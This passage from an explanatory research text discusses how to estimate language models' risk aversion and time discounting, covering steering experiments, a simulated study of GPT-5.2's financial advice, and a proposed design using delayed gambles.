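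The questions can't separate curvature from discounting. Mráz and Shenk repeated every comparison at eight scales, with the immediate sum ranging from $30 to $800, but they multiplied both sums by the same factor. As explained earlier, only the ratio of the two sums matters to a CRRA chooser when ω is zero. Comparing results across the scales could show whether ω is above zero or whether the model has a magnitude effect, but the published multiples combine all eight.

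Even so, curvature is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the effect is so large. Under any discount function, curvature scales the logarithm of the required multiple by 1/(1−r). Steering towards the short term multiplied the average logarithm by about 2.2. If r was 0 before steering, a rise to 0.54 would explain this. Steering towards the long term divided the average by almost 9, which would require r to fall to about −8. Someone with that r would turn down a sure $90 for a 50% chance of $100. Steering therefore probably changed how the model treats delay, or made it favour whatever sounds long-term.

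The second possibility is hard to exclude because, as Mráz and Shenk acknowledge, the long-term answers in the training questions also tended to be more abstract and strategic. They also found that a moderate push towards the long term improved the model's travel plans on a planning benchmark, so the direction affects more than the model's preference for earlier payments.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the smaller Qwen3-4B in a similar way. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4, but text quality declined at a slightly higher steering strength. The model also failed a basic test of reasoning about time. When a prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 due in six months could arrive in time, yet the model chose the sum due in ten years about half the time, largely because of the order of the options.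 Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time. Because Qwen3-4B often missed the deadline, the steering effect is weak evidence that its discount function changed.

Neither team included gambles. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) applies steering to risk instead. An obvious next experiment is to steer one model along a risk direction and, separately, along a time direction, measuring both r and ρ each time. If the risk direction changed only r and the time direction changed only ρ, there would be much stronger evidence that the two parameters describe separate features of the model.

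### A joint estimate from financial advice

The closest thing to a joint estimate comes from a model's advice rather than its choices. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans to write prompts asking for help with spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 90 who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. For each simulated person at each age, they drew a prompt from someone in a similar situation, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the advice into dollar amounts. Random wages, job losses and market returns then determined the person's finances for the following year.

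Choukhmane and colleagues expressed the advice as preferences by jointly estimating r and the discount factor δ in a standard life-cycle model. They used the simulated method of moments, which searches for the parameter values that bring the life-cycle model's summary statistics as close as possible to those of the simulated advice. The method uses no likelihood for individual answers.

Portfolio and saving decisions can separate the two parameters. In the textbook case of a CRRA investor without wages, the best share to hold in stocks is

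share = (extra return of stocks) / (r × variance of returns)

which doesn't depend on δ. GPT-5.2 recommended holding about 65% in stocks on average. If stocks return six percentage points more than bonds with a standard deviation of 18%, this share implies an r of about 2.8. Future wages act somewhat like a safe asset and make a higher share in stocks attractive, so a worker who holds 65% must have an even higher r. Once r is known, the amount saved is informative about δ. An r found this way applies to a household's whole consumption, so it is not comparable with the 0.5 from the budgets of points.

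The fitted δ was unusually high, so the advice looked extremely patient. But much of the advice followed simple rules, such as saving a round percentage of income and withdrawing a fixed share of savings each year in retirement. Retirees who followed it spent their savings more slowly than the theory prescribes. A model without such rules can reproduce this slow spending by assuming that people care a great deal about their last years. The high δ may therefore reflect a withdrawal rule rather than patience.

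No combination of r and δ fits other parts of the advice well. Simulated people cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings to avoid the cut, which a patient chooser with curved utility would not do. A more detailed prompt written by the researchers reduced this problem, so the estimate also depends on what users ask.

### A design that could separate the two

A joint experiment could build every menu from delayed gambles. The model would choose between a chance p of winning x and a chance q of winning y, paid t years later. With CRRA utility, r below 1, no background consumption and the choice rule from the Danish price lists,

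ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = κ × [ln(q/p) + (1−r) ln(y/x) − t ln(1+ρ) + n ln β]

where n is 1 if the sooner prize is immediate and 0 if it has a front-end delay. Each unknown has its own regression slope. Suppose the slopes are 10 on ln(q/p), 7.6 on ln(y/x), −1.4 on t and −0.3 on n. Then κ is 10, r is 0.24, ρ is 15% and β is 0.97.

If all payments were guaranteed, ln(q/p) would always be zero, and the analyst could not separate r from ρ. It is also more plausible that κ is the same in every prompt when all the prompts describe gambles than when half describe lotteries and half describe payment dates.

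The menus need several values of each quantity, and these values should vary independently. Four probability ratios, four payment ratios, four delays, and versions with and without a front-end delay make 128 menus. Three levels of stakes raise this to 384, and mirroring every menu to remove position bias raises it to 768. Ten wordings of each menu bring the total to 7,680 prompts, fewer than half the number of answers that Buchanan and Foster collected from each closed model. One query per prompt is enough if the researcher can read the token probabilities.

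The equation makes three assumptions that other questions would have to check:

- **Undistorted probabilities.** Gambles with two non-zero prizes on a single date, at several probabilities, would help to separate curvature from probability weighting.
- **The same curvature for risk and time.** Bundles that pay on two dates would measure curvature across dates, r_T. If it differs from r, the model needs both.
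- **No background consumption.** The researcher should state a value for ω, report how the estimates change with others, and vary the stakes by a factor of 100 or more to test it.

The standard error of r should include variation across wordings. Suppose the estimate of r has a standard deviation of 0.15 across wordings, and the choice of menus adds a standard error of 0.03 within each one. A study with one wording then has a true standard error of about 0.15, and using ten times as many menus would hardly reduce it. Averaging over ten wordings reduces it to about 0.05. Each wording should be used for both the risk and the time choices, because if r comes from one wording and the time choices from another, any difference between the wordings becomes an error in ρ.

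Before querying a language model, the researcher should run the whole procedure on simulated choosers with known values of r, ρ and β, including values near 1 for r and β. The researcher could then use Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning test to give a real model a chosen r and ρ together. Some of the simulated choosers should follow rules of thumb. One that multiplies each prize by its probability and discounts it at a 5% bank rate would be estimated to have r = 0, ρ = 5% and β = 1, with an excellent fit. No analysis of these menus could reveal the rule, so some prompts would have to state a different bank rate. The researcher could also include choices that involve neither risk nor delay, like Chen and colleagues' food budgets, and check whether they produce the same r.

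Finally, the researcher should set aside some menus and at least one wording before fitting anything. The most useful menus to set aside are outside the fitted range, such as a five-year delay when the longest fitted delay is two years. The researcher should then compare how well the fitted parameters and simple rules predict the new choices. Such rules include always taking the prize with the higher expected value, or waiting whenever the later prize returns more than 5% a year. If a rule predicts equally well, there is little reason to describe the model by its r and ρ.
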